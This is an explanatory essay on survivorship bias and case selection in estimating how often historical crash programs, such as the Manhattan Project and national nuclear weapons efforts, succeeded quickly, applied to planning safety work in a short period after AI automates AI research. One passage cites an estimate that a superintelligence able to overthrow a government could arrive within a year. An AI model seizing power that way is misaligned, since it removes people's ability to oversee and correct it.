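# Case selection and survivorship bias in estimates drawn from historical crash programs

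## Crash programs, reference classes and the months-long AI safety period

In a crash program, a government or company commits exceptional money, people and priority to reaching a stated goal by a deadline, or ahead of a rival or a threat. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. It cost $2 billion in the dollars of the time. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, note that it went from a standstill in 1942 to two types of working weapon in three years.

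One way to predict how a crash program will go is to look at how earlier ones went. Those earlier cases form a reference class, and the share of them that had a given outcome is the base rate. For example, a homeowner who wonders whether a builder will finish a kitchen by Christmas might use the builder's last 20 kitchens as the reference class. If the builder finished five of them on time, the base rate of on-time completion is 25 percent.

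Survivorship bias is the error that arises because failed cases have dropped out of the record. The homeowner would fall into it by judging the builder from the photographs in the brochure. Wartime bomb programs supply a historical case. Germany had one too, and fear of it drove the American sprint. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a sprint in June 1942, when the armaments chief Albert Speer and the program's physicists thought a weapon would take three to four years. Germany never built one, so its program seldom comes up when people recall fast wartime science, and the Manhattan Project stands alone with a success rate of one in one. (Whether the German effort was a crash program at all, given that decision, is something the compiler of a careful list has to settle.)

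Selection on the outcome is a related fault in which the compiler chooses cases because of how they ended. Survivorship bias can arise without any such choice, because records and memories of successes survive better than those of failures.

### The AI safety period

These ideas matter for AI because some people expect a deadline of months for AI safety work. AI systems already do part of the research at the companies that build them. Once they do nearly all of it, progress could accelerate toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost any task. The AI safety period is the months just before or during this automation in which people would have to finish the safety work.

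Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, describes the months-long AI safety period in detail in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Cotra imagines a warning that AI has fully or almost fully automated research at the leading lab. Progress that people had expected over ten, 20 or 30 years might then arrive in a year or two, or even in six months. Society might learn that it has "six months or 12 months or 18 months" until radical superintelligence. Cotra would use that time to turn as much AI labor as possible away from building better AI and toward protection. That labor would go first to alignment, which means making AI systems honest and getting them to do what people ask. It would then go to finding and patching software flaws before attackers can exploit them, defending against new pathogens, and building tools that help people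 negotiate and reason together.

For this to work, Cotra says, the period must last at least six months or a year by default, without any drastic slowdown. If AI went from a certain level of generality to superintelligence in days or weeks, nobody would have time to respond, and perhaps nobody would even notice. AI systems also have to gain abilities in a helpful order. Systems that were brilliant at AI research but poor at everything else could bring the world closer to superintelligence while being no use for protective work.

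Six months is the minimum that makes the plan worth trying, but Cotra does not think it is sufficient. Cotra says even 12 months is "just not enough time" to get everything in order, and would vote to make the transition at least ten times longer if a clear warning came. In July 2026 six writers, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, made a similar proposal. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that they want development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year."

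Cotra guesses that if the plan missed its deadline, it would be mainly because companies never really launched the emergency effort, not because the work was too hard. The companies say they will use AI to make later AI safe, but they attach no numbers to that promise, and they will be under pressure from competitors. A company with AI labor equivalent to 100,000 very capable people might put the equivalent of only 100 on safety.

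Others describe a period of roughly the same length. *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a plan for a hypothetical AI developer, considers it plausible that vastly superhuman AI could follow within a year of automated AI research. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, there would be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control such a system. Patel (2026) writes in *Paul Christiano*, summarizing the interview, that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution during the acceleration.

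Evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that the period may be close. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an 11-week investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but let METR publish its main conclusions. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if one includes other labs' models.

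Researchers disagree about what follows from a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the report to mean that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks nearer, but thinks a runaway afterward is far from inevitable, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Anyone estimating what safety work could achieve in the period therefore has to treat its length as unknown, since it might be half a year or several years.

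### How people use the historical record

No one has lived through a months-long AI safety period, so people argue from earlier projects that were done quickly. A popular source is "Fast," a web page on which Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, collects examples of people "quickly accomplishing ambitious things together." It has 24 entries, most with durations in days. A team at Lockheed designed and delivered the P-80, the first jet fighter the US Air Force used, in 143 days. Builders laid 1,700 miles of the Alaska Highway in 234 days. Apollo 8 left for the moon 134 days after NASA decided to send it there. Moderna shipped the first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine for clinical study 45 days after the publication of the virus's genome, and trials and regulatory work took another 266 days. The slowest project listed, the first French high-speed rail line, took 1,975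 days.

All 24 reached their goals. The page's contrasting cases, such as the San Francisco bus lane that took around 7,600 days and the Californian high-speed railway that is still unfinished, are ordinary public works that went slowly, not emergency efforts that failed. New entries are likely to preserve this pattern because Collison asks readers to send them, preferably with sources, and a reader who knows of a hurried aircraft that never flew has no reason to write in.

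Collison's list is also inconsistent in what it includes and how it measures time. Few people would call Disneyland or Amazon Prime a crash program, and Shenzhen's gain of a million residents in one year was not a program at all. The Manhattan Project is missing. The entries' durations start from quite different events. Collison set out to show that speed is possible and to ask why so many of the physical projects date from before 1970, and these inconsistencies don't undermine that purpose. They become a problem when someone treats the list as a sample of crash programs.

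Proposals for AI safety rely on the Manhattan Project more than on any other precedent. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), written by Samuel Hammond for the Foundation for American Innovation, is among the more concrete. Hammond wants the US government to bring the heads of the leading AI companies into a joint venture, make them collaborate on alignment research, and move the riskiest training runs into government data centers with no connection to outside networks. Academic researchers would get access to large models, and the government would get its own platform for training them. Hammond compares an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4, then the leading model, with $24 billion in today's money for the Manhattan Project. He concedes that "a Manhattan Project for X" is a cliché that seldom merits the hype, but argues that AI is the rare exception because the danger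 is so great and the time so short. That is a good reason to launch a program, but not a reason to expect it to finish on time.

Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) likewise calls for a "San Francisco Project" that would gather the brightest minds to work out how to build safe AI before anyone builds human-level general AI. Byrd (2024), in *A+AI*, asks the government to fund a "crash project" of research on threats from AI. Alignment is among the project's possible goals, though Byrd grants that nobody can yet define it.

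Much of the talk of a new Manhattan Project is not about safety. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites a 2024 recommendation to Congress for such a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and a US energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe* calls for a single initiative to cover both capabilities and alignment. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* adds the American COVID-19 vaccine program to the usual models, the Manhattan Project and Apollo. All three programs succeeded. None of these proposals is modeled on a failure such as the Superconducting Super Collider, the American particle accelerator that Congress canceled in 1993 after its cost had risen to $12 billion.

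Martin and Halina object that people who invoke the Manhattan Project or Apollo borrow the "implications of success" that come with the name. They add that most of the hard science for the Manhattan Project was already in place in 1942, after about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and that its goal was unusually clear. A crash program in a field whose principles are unknown or still changing would be much riskier.

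In *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, Van Merwijk (2022) imagined a project with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of top AI scientists, begun when powerful AI is months or a few years away. He doubted that even 40 such scientists, motivated and well funded, could solve the alignment problem in a few years without a better roadmap than existed at the time. He was writing in March 2022, before AI systems could do much research themselves, so his doubt about the number of scientists has weakened more than his doubt about the roadmap.

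The discussion under that post shows that whether a project counts as a success can depend on which goal it is judged against. One commenter, sanxiyn, held that the scientists had aimed to build a bomb before the war in Europe ended, and that the Manhattan Project failed by this standard. Van Merwijk answered that the right test was whether they had a bomb before an Axis power did, which makes the project a success. By sanxiyn's informal reconstruction, people on the project gave themselves about an even chance of finishing in time once they knew how much uranium they needed. If that is right, the outcome looked much less certain in advance than it does in hindsight.

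Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of them raise these same problems, warning that the historical record may be biased, that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and that a sample of one is a poor basis for conclusions. Hatz still defends the analogy, arguing that it can supply concepts, cautionary tales and bold policy ideas even where the two technologies differ. That seems right, and unlike a forecast, these uses don't require a success rate.

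The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, rejects plans that put off safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, and he uses the Manhattan Project as a cautionary tale. Soviet spies got into the project despite its security. If ideas leaked from an AI project at a similar rate, rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have very little time for safety. Ord's inference also rests on a single program, but it needs less evidence because one serious leak is enough to show that secrecy can fail.

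### The quantity to estimate

What a planner needs is a probability. Let *m* be a number of months and *T* the time from the launch of an emergency effort to the completion of its task. The quantity is then

p(m) = P(T ≤ m, given that someone launches an emergency effort on a task of this kind).

A program that never reaches its goal has no finite *T*, but it still counts among the launches. The phrase "of this kind" also matters, because p(m) differs between writing software and testing a vaccine.

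One case is enough to show that such speed has happened. Collison's list, for example, shows that a new jet fighter doesn't have to take years. But one success shows only that p(m) is above zero, which is as compatible with 2 percent as with 90. The list is also not a representative sample of crash programs, because it includes only finished projects that somebody admired for their speed and omits programs that failed. Someone who treated it as one might put p(6) at 38 percent and p(12) at 58 percent, since by the list's own dates nine of its 24 entries took less than six months and 14 took a year or less.

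A forecast for AI safety depends not only on p(m) but also on the length of the period and whether anyone launches the effort, which was Cotra's main worry. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that periods of six, 12 and 18 months are equally likely, and that p(m) for some task is 5, 15 and 25 percent respectively. The average is 15 percent. If the chance of a real launch is only 50 percent, whatever the length of the period, the forecast falls to 7.5 percent. Past crash programs can inform p(m), but they provide little evidence about the other two inputs.

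Estimating p(m) from historical accounts takes six steps, and their order matters because someone who already knows the answer can skew the early ones.

1. Write the inclusion rule, the test that decides whether a program belongs in the reference class. The estimator fixes it in advance and lets it refer only to what people knew at launch, such as the budget, the priority and the deadline. This is harder than it sounds. Hatz worked from explicit criteria, yet one of them excluded works that made no recommendation for AI, which may have thinned out the authors who thought the nuclear comparison useless.
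2. Find the cases. The ideal source is a sampling frame, a list of all programs launched that someone drew up without regard to their results.
3. Date them. Each program needs a start date, the event from which its duration runs, and a note of its groundwork: the knowledge, designs, staff and plant that it used and that existed before that date. Some programs will show censoring, which means that observation ended before they had either reached the goal or failed.
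4. Weight them. A case weight is a number saying how much one past case counts in the estimate. Unequal weights and overlapping cases make a list worth less than its length suggests, and the effective number of cases expresses this as a count of equally weighted, independent ones.
5. Compute p(m) for each length of period that matters, along with a range that reflects how few cases there are.
6. Test the result by changing the doubtful choices one at a time. If p(12) halves when the Manhattan Project leaves the list, the estimate was mostly a fact about the Manhattan Project.

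## How leaving out failures biases the estimate

Someone who knows that a list omits failures will want to know how much difference this makes. Suppose governments and companies have launched *N* crash programs, and a share *p* of them succeeded. Each success gets onto the list with probability *a*, and each failure with probability *b*. On average the list then holds *Npa* successes and *N*(1 − *p*)*b* failures. Dividing the successes by the failures gives the odds of success on the list:

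odds on the list = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *a*/*b*

Selective listing multiplies the true odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by *a*/*b*. *N* cancels out, so a list of 500 programs is just as biased as a list of 20 if the compiler found them the same way.

Suppose 100 programs have a true success rate of 30 percent (*p* = 0.30), and 80 percent of successes (*a* = 0.80) but only 5 percent of failures (*b* = 0.05) reach the list. The list then contains 24 of the 30 successes and 3.5 of the 70 failures, so its success rate is 24/27.5, or 87 percent. The odds of success on the list are 24 to 3.5, or 6.86. Dividing these odds by *a*/*b*, which is 16, recovers the true odds of 0.43, equivalent to a probability of 0.43/1.43, or 30 percent.

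The correction is only as good as the ratio that goes into it. The same list, with 87 percent successes, is compatible with very different true rates:

| *a*/*b* | True success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 8 | 46% |
| 16 | 30% |
| 32 | 18% |

Nobody has measured this ratio for crash programs, but there is some evidence about it for news in general. Eskreis-Winkler and three co-authors (2026) found in *The Failure Gap* that people hear about failure less often than it happens. Kara-Yakoubian (2026) reports in *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong* that the team searched about 2.4 million news articles and asked roughly 3,000 participants to estimate failure rates in more than 30 domains. Participants guessed too low even for competitive sports, where every win is also a loss for the other side.

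In sport the true odds of success are even, so the ratio of reported successes to reported failures estimates *a*/*b*. Since 1851 the New York Times has published about 596,000 articles about success and 370,000 about failure, and its sports section has a similar imbalance. This suggests that *a*/*b* is between 1.5 and 2. At a ratio of 2, a true success rate of 30 percent would look like 46 percent. I expect the ratio to be much higher for lists of admired feats than for a newspaper, which has to report defeats too.

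The formula can't be inverted when a list contains no failures. For example, all 24 entries on Patrick Collison's page reached their goals. If the true rate were 30 percent and *a*/*b* were 16, a list of 24 would contain no failures about 4 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent if *a*/*b* were 100. If the compiler accepts only accomplishments, *b* is zero, and the list would contain no failures whatever the true rate was.

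Selection also distorts estimates of speed, because people remember a fast success better than a slow one. Suppose that of 100 programs, ten finish within a year, 20 finish later and 70 fail, and that their chances of being listed are 80, 40 and 5 percent respectively. On average, the list will hold eight fast successes, eight slow ones and 3.5 failures. A reader would put *p*(12), the chance of finishing within 12 months, at 41 percent when it is really 10 percent. Looking only at finished programs would still overstate speed, since half of those on the list took a year or less, compared with a third of all finished programs.

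One way to estimate *a* and *b* is to find a field with a complete list of launches and count how many of its successes and failures appear on the popular lists. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, note that statisticians sometimes oversample a rare outcome on purpose. They collect the successes and add a random sample of failures. They can correct the result afterward because they know the rate at which they drew each group. An estimator can make the same correction by giving each listed failure more weight.

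However, *b* isn't the same for every failure. The Superconducting Super Collider is much easier to find, because Congress debated its cancellation in public, than a classified project that an agency quietly closed after eight months. A compiler who looks for failures will therefore tend to add large, expensive, public ones, and may end up with a reasonable success rate but a wrong idea of what a typical failure is like.

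### Traits that look like causes

People also study famous crash programs to learn what made them work. They find urgency, plenty of money and a forceful leader, but without failed programs for comparison, they can't tell whether any of these mattered.

Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Jerker Denrell, who studies organizations, illustrates the point for students by noting that all successful executives brush their teeth, but nobody thinks this explains their success. Denrell came to the problem at a seminar where the speaker said that people who had founded several companies were unusually persistent and could win support for widely doubted projects. It struck Denrell that someone would need the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly." A founder who gives up early or can't persuade anyone to invest loses very little.

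The problem is worse for crash programs because some of the supposed causes of success are part of the definition. All crash programs, including the failures, have exceptional money and priority. The only way to find out whether money and priority help is to compare crash programs with ordinary ones that had similar goals. Leadership does vary among crash programs, but it is hard to judge fairly. Denrell observes that people call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly. Researchers comparing leaders should rate them from documents written before the outcome was known.

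Denrell's paper *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) argues that risky practices can seem to improve performance in a sample of survivors even if they make no difference in the full population. The same goes for concentrating resources on one thing instead of spreading them. Suppose a hundred crash programs each commit to a single design, and 30 finish in a year while 70 collapse. Another hundred each develop several designs side by side, and all of them finish in three years. Someone who looks only at finished programs will see that the single-design programs took a third of the time, and may well recommend that approach, though it fails 70 percent of the time.

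The Manhattan Project's managers were unsure which production method would work, according to Stine's (2009) comparison for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. They therefore built plants for two bomb fuels, enriched uranium at Oak Ridge and plutonium at Hanford.

It is possible to learn something about causes from successes alone, if one also knows how common the trait is among all programs. Lifchits and colleagues show this with Bayes' theorem. Writing *S* for success and *T* for the trait,

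P(*S* | *T*) / P(*S*) = P(*T* | *S*) / P(*T*)

Suppose 90 percent of successful programs had a forceful leader. If 90 percent of all programs launched also had one, the ratio of the two shares is 1, and knowing that a program has such a leader shouldn't change a forecaster's estimate. If only 60 percent did, the ratio is 1.5, and a 30 percent base rate of success rises to 45 percent for programs with a forceful leader. This wouldn't prove that the leader caused the success, since forceful leaders might choose easier projects. The calculation also needs a representative sample of successes, and famous successes are unlikely to be representative.

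Readers may not allow for selection even when they know about it. Lifchits and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,317 participants. Some saw five "unicorns," startups worth over $1 billion, each with a founder who had graduated from college. Others saw the same five companies, but each with a co-founder who had dropped out. A third group saw no examples. Participants had to acknowledge that the examples were selected to fit a particular story. They then bet on which of two unnamed founders, one graduate and one dropout, had started a unicorn, and received a $1 bonus if they chose a founder who had.

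Of the participants who saw examples of graduates, 87 percent bet on the graduate, compared with 32 percent of those who saw dropouts and 47 percent of those who saw no examples. Most participants in every group were at least fairly confident, and many gave causal explanations, such as that graduates are persistent or dropouts are creative. The experiment measured a single choice about a subject most participants probably knew little about, so the 55-point gap between the graduate and dropout groups may not carry over to an experienced analyst. But the result suggests that noting at the top of a list that the cases are all successes isn't enough.

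### Retesting arguments on wider sets of cases

Political scientists have argued about this problem for decades because they often study striking outcomes such as revolutions. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) checked arguments from well-known work against other cases.

Some scholars argued that repressing labor helps poor countries grow, based largely on Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast while their governments kept unions weak. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labor repression, using US government human rights reports, and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 percent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth.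 Choosing cases from East Asia had much the same effect as choosing them for their growth, because the region grew unusually fast.

Geddes then turned to Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions*, which explains the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by military pressure from abroad. Skocpol looked at some countries without revolutions, but not to test this part of the argument. Geddes examined Latin American countries that seemed to have the social structure Skocpol considered necessary, and looked for revolutions within 20 years of a serious defeat in war. No revolution followed seven of the eight defeats. The exception was Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had its revolution in 1952. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without any such defeat. Geddes didn't choose these countries at random, but being in Latin America isn't a proxy for having had a revolution, in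 the way that being in East Asia is for fast growth.

The last example was the economist Albert Hirschman's suggestion that inflation in Chile might fade as rival groups learned that they couldn't all win. His figures ended in 1961. Inflation was 33 percent in 1959, then 5 percent in 1960 and 10 percent in 1961. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of lasting improvement. A study of a crash program can mislead in the same way if it stops just after a promising test.

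Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, agree that selection bias is common and serious, but they dispute all three of Geddes's retests. They point out that Skocpol limited her theory to wealthy agrarian states without a colonial past and explicitly excluded Mexico and Bolivia. Hirschman had added that the opposite reading of Chile was also possible, but Geddes left out that sentence when quoting him. On labor repression, one of Geddes's wider comparisons omitted some of the East Asian countries, and Collier and Mahoney would classify Chile and Argentina differently. They think that with those changes the comparison might show a substantial positive relationship after all.

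They also argue that the labor result is in the opposite direction from what selection bias would produce. Keeping only cases with high outcomes usually weakens the measured effect of a real cause. In their illustration, the slope relating cause to outcome falls from 0.77 in the full set of cases to 0.18 among cases whose outcome is 120 or more on a scale of 200. The slope falls because a case with little of the cause can reach 120 only if something else has raised its outcome.

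Suppose money does speed up crash programs. A poorly funded program will then get onto a list of fast finishers only if it had an easy task, a lot of groundwork already done or good luck. The slow, poorly funded programs will be missing, so money will seem to matter less than it does. A reader of such a list can therefore go wrong in either direction, by crediting money because every program had it, or by dismissing it because the programs with the most didn't finish first.

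Collier and Mahoney describe a related mistake. Researchers who study extreme cases closely are likely to find the unusual combination of circumstances that made each case extreme. This can be a real discovery, but it is a mistake to apply it to ordinary cases. A historian might show convincingly that a particular general's temperament was crucial to one project, but that finding might not be much help to someone planning another.

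The objection about Skocpol also matters because a retest is fair only if the new cases fall within the scope of the original claim. If someone claims that crash programs succeed when the science is already known, a failed search for a cure doesn't refute the claim if the science was still unknown. But whoever makes the claim has to define its scope using facts available when the program launched, and can't call the science unknown just because the program failed.

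Hirschman was also at the center of a dispute about how far one can generalize from a few projects. *Development Projects Observed* (1967) drew on 11 projects financed by the World Bank. Hirschman proposed that planners underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to overcome them. In his account, a "hiding hand" conceals the difficulties, so people start worthwhile projects that an accurate forecast would have discouraged. If this is generally true, optimism at the start of a crash program may be an advantage.

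Bent Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 projects in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016). They reasoned that if he was right, benefits should usually exceed forecasts by more than costs do. The reverse was much more common, and projects typically cost more than planned and delivered less. Lavagnon Ika replied in 2018 that this was a straw man, because Hirschman was interested in how people solve problems, which comparing costs and benefits with forecasts doesn't capture. The reply seems fair as a reading of Hirschman, but it gives much less support to optimism as a policy. An estimator needs to know how often people solve the problems they didn't foresee, and Hirschman's 11 projects can't show that. Even the sample of 2,062 may be too favorable, because researchers can compare benefits with forecasts only for projects that went into operation.

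### What happened to the imitators

A better test of the Manhattan Project and Apollo as models is to look at programs launched in imitation of them. Whether a program was launched in imitation of them doesn't depend on how it ended.

President Richard Nixon used his State of the Union address in January 1971 to ask for a campaign to cure cancer, with the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken people to the moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December. Some champions of what became known as the War on Cancer hoped for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976, but none was found. The US death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke and partly because of better detection and treatment, some of which grew out of research the program paid for. The War on Cancer accomplished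 a good deal over 50 years, but it counts as a failure if it is judged by the hope of a cure within five.

In November 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, Nixon announced Project Independence, again invoking both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The goal was for the United States to meet its own energy needs by 1980, but that year the country still imported more than a third of its oil.

That year Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help industry make oil substitutes from coal and shale. The law set targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and two million by 1992. The corporation never came close to the first target and closed in 1986. Stine attributes its closure to lower energy prices, environmental problems, administrative difficulties and a lack of support from the Reagan administration.

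It would be easy to put this down to money. Stine's figures, in 2008 dollars, make that only partly convincing:

| | Average per year | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Federal energy technology research, 1975–80 | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The energy programs received as much per year as Apollo and more than the Manhattan Project, but at their peak they received only a quarter as large a share of GDP as either. Someone could reasonably argue that they weren't a crash program, even though President Jimmy Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war." Excluding them for this reason is acceptable if the inclusion rule sets a minimum share of GDP and applies it to the successes as well.

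Stine puts more emphasis on goals and customers. The Manhattan Project had to build a bomb, and Apollo had to land astronauts on the moon and bring them back. The government was the customer for both. The energy programs were supposed to provide a variety of energy sources, compete commercially and protect the environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Private companies also had to want the results. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, a plant that worked perfectly could still fail commercially.

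These differences are plausible explanations, but Stine compares only three efforts, and they differ in many ways. Adding the Superconducting Super Collider to the comparison shows that a clear goal is not enough for success, because Congress canceled it even though it had a definite goal and a government customer.

Stine describes a less orderly Manhattan Project than most tributes do. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the project cost $2.2 billion through 1946, about 15 times as much. In early 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially a blank check, although they knew almost nothing about the work. If they had treated the project as Congress later treated the Super Collider, the atomic bomb might now be an example of a failed crash program.

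People who are skeptical of new Manhattan Projects tend to cite these three disappointing imitators, which is also selection on the outcome, so the three cases don't establish a failure rate of 100 percent. Operation Warp Speed, which President Donald Trump compared to the Manhattan Project when announcing it in 2020, succeeded. A proper count would include every program whose founders made the comparison, even minor ones that nobody has cited since. The three cases do show that a program can miss its goal despite a president's backing, a large budget and an inspiring precedent.

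Samuel Hammond's AI safety proposal would copy features of the Manhattan Project, such as central direction and isolated facilities. The Manhattan Project's use of these features is weak evidence that they would make alignment research succeed, though they might be good ideas for other reasons, such as making theft harder.

### Lists with too many failures

The formula also applies when failures are more likely than successes to reach the list. In that case, *a*/*b* is less than 1 and the list makes people too pessimistic.

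This may have happened with one of the most quoted statistics in software. In 1994 the Standish Group, a research company, reported that software projects overran their budgets by an average of 189 percent. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken compared this with three surveys published between 1984 and 1992, which found average overruns of 33 or 34 percent. The Standish figure left out successful projects, so the comparison isn't exact, but these were only 16 percent of the total, too few to account for the gap.

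Jørgensen and Moløkken found a possible explanation in Standish's own description of its method. The company said it had contacted a random sample of senior IT executives, "asking them to share failure stories." It collected 365 surveys, more than any of the three earlier studies, but a larger sample doesn't correct the bias if the request favors failures. If executives were three times as likely to report a failure as a success, a reported success rate of 16 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 36 percent.

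The definition of the overrun is also unclear. In some places Standish described projects as costing 189 percent of their estimates, which is an overrun of only 89 percent. Jørgensen and Moløkken asked the company how it had selected projects, and it replied that telling them would be like giving away its business. They say they haven't proved the figure is biased. A column in Communications of the ACM notes that nobody outside Standish knows how much of the data came from that request.

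Standish's later surveys add to the doubt. Jørgensen and Moløkken report average overruns of 142 percent for 1996, 69 percent for 1998 and 43 percent for 2002. Either software managers improved very quickly, or the surveys were measuring different things. InfoQ reports that Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, was himself worried by the shift between 1994 and 1996, when cost overruns dropped steeply while the share of failed projects rose from 31 to 40 percent. The company held back the 1996 survey while it investigated.

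The column describes an earlier, clearer case. In the 1980s, people often cited a study by the US government's audit office as evidence of a software crisis. A researcher later reread the study and found it stated openly that its projects were already known to be failing.

An inflated failure rate can do practical harm. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project that cost about two and a half times its estimate. A report on the project concluded that this wasn't so bad, because the industry average was worse. A planner who used a list of notorious government fiascos to forecast an AI safety effort might likewise accept a badly run program as normal, or might decide not to launch one at all.

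### What successes alone can show

Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba argued that studies that look only at cases with the same outcome can teach us nothing about causes. Collier and Mahoney think this goes too far. Their defense of such studies is worth applying to crash programs, because most people who cite the Manhattan Project aren't computing a success rate.

Successes can show that something is possible, as Collison's list shows that projects can be completed quickly. How much they prove about a new task depends on how similar it is to the earlier ones. The atomic bomb, for example, showed how fast a government could turn existing physics into a weapon, but not how fast it could produce the physics.

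Successes can also rule out supposed requirements, because if a program succeeded without some condition, that condition wasn't necessary. Adding failures to the list would not change this conclusion. Collier and Mahoney connect this reasoning with John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, which looks for what cases with the same outcome have in common. Apollo reached the moon without a world war, so a world war isn't necessary for a crash program to succeed. The Manhattan Project kept its purpose from most of Congress while Apollo worked in public, so neither secrecy nor publicity is necessary.

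Showing that a condition is necessary takes more evidence. If 24 successful programs were a random sample of all successes and every one had the condition, one could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 12 percent of successful programs lack it. That might be a good reason to insist on the condition, but not to expect success once it is met, since every failed program might have met it too, just as the unsuccessful executives in Denrell's example might brush their teeth as regularly as the successful ones.

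Collier and Mahoney also value close study of successes as a source of hypotheses, especially when researchers know little about the outcome. A researcher who spends years on Apollo may notice something that nobody would have thought to record in a survey of 200 programs. Researchers can also partly make up for the absence of real failures by asking what would have happened if one circumstance had been different. For example, would the bomb have been ready in 1945 if the project had chosen only one fuel? Historians can give well-informed answers to such questions, though they can't check them against an actual case.

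None of these methods gives *p*(*m*). A planner can start from successes when asking whether six months of emergency work could ever solve a problem like alignment, but deciding how much to rely on such work also requires the failures.

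## Compiling a complete list: nuclear weapons programs, including Germany's

To capture failures as well as successes, a compiler can define membership by the decision to launch, find a sampling frame, log every exclusion with its reason, and have a second person code the cases. National nuclear weapons programs are the only kind of crash program that scholars have tried to list in full. Their lists show how these steps work in practice and how easily a failure can still be left out.

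### From a decision to a list

The decision to launch a program is a good test for including it in the list because leaders make that decision before anyone knows the outcome. *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”* (Jo and Gartzke 2006) dates each program from the year the country's highest decision maker authorized it to the year the highest decision maker terminated it. The American program starts in January 1942, when President Franklin Roosevelt approved a plan to develop nuclear weapons. The French program starts in December 1954, when Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France authorized it.

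This rule is hard to apply when leaders kept their decisions secret. For countries that are not official nuclear powers, Jo and Gartzke use the year in which nuclear activities, such as building reactors or uranium plants, noticeably increased. That works for programs that got as far as building something. But if a leader ordered a program and nobody built anything, there was no increase to notice, and the compiler may miss the program because it failed.

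The sampling frame can be a list of countries that were able to attempt a nuclear weapons program. Jo and Gartzke scored 192 countries, over more than 60 years, on seven resources for a bomb program: uranium deposits, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear engineers, specialists in electronics and explosives, nitric acid production and electricity. A compiler could take every country above a certain score and search its records for a decision to launch a program. *Almost nuclear* (2015) gives a shorter list, of 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs. This list is less suitable because some countries may have acquired that capacity through a weapons program that was going well. For other kinds of crash program, a compiler could use budgets, laws and procurement orders, which officials write before the outcome is known.

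Jo and Gartzke explain why they left out three doubtful cases. Australia took part in the British program but had none of its own. Egypt had nuclear ambitions in the late 1950s and 1960s but failed to acquire the large reactors it needed to produce plutonium. In Argentina, the physicist Ronald Richter worked on a nuclear project in 1951 and 1952. Jo and Gartzke weren't sure this was ever a weapons program, and left it out because it ended in Richter's arrest and mass dismissals.

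Jo and Gartzke excluded Egypt because it failed to get reactors and Argentina because of an arrest. Both reasons are outcomes, unlike their reason for excluding Australia. Inclusion should have depended on whether President Gamal Abdel Nasser and President Juan Perón authorized a weapons program. Hibbs (2013), in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, reports that Perón wanted the bomb and trusted Richter, a fraudster who claimed to know nuclear secrets. Being swindled is one way a program can fail. Because Jo and Gartzke published their reasons, a reader who disagrees can restore Egypt and Argentina and recalculate.

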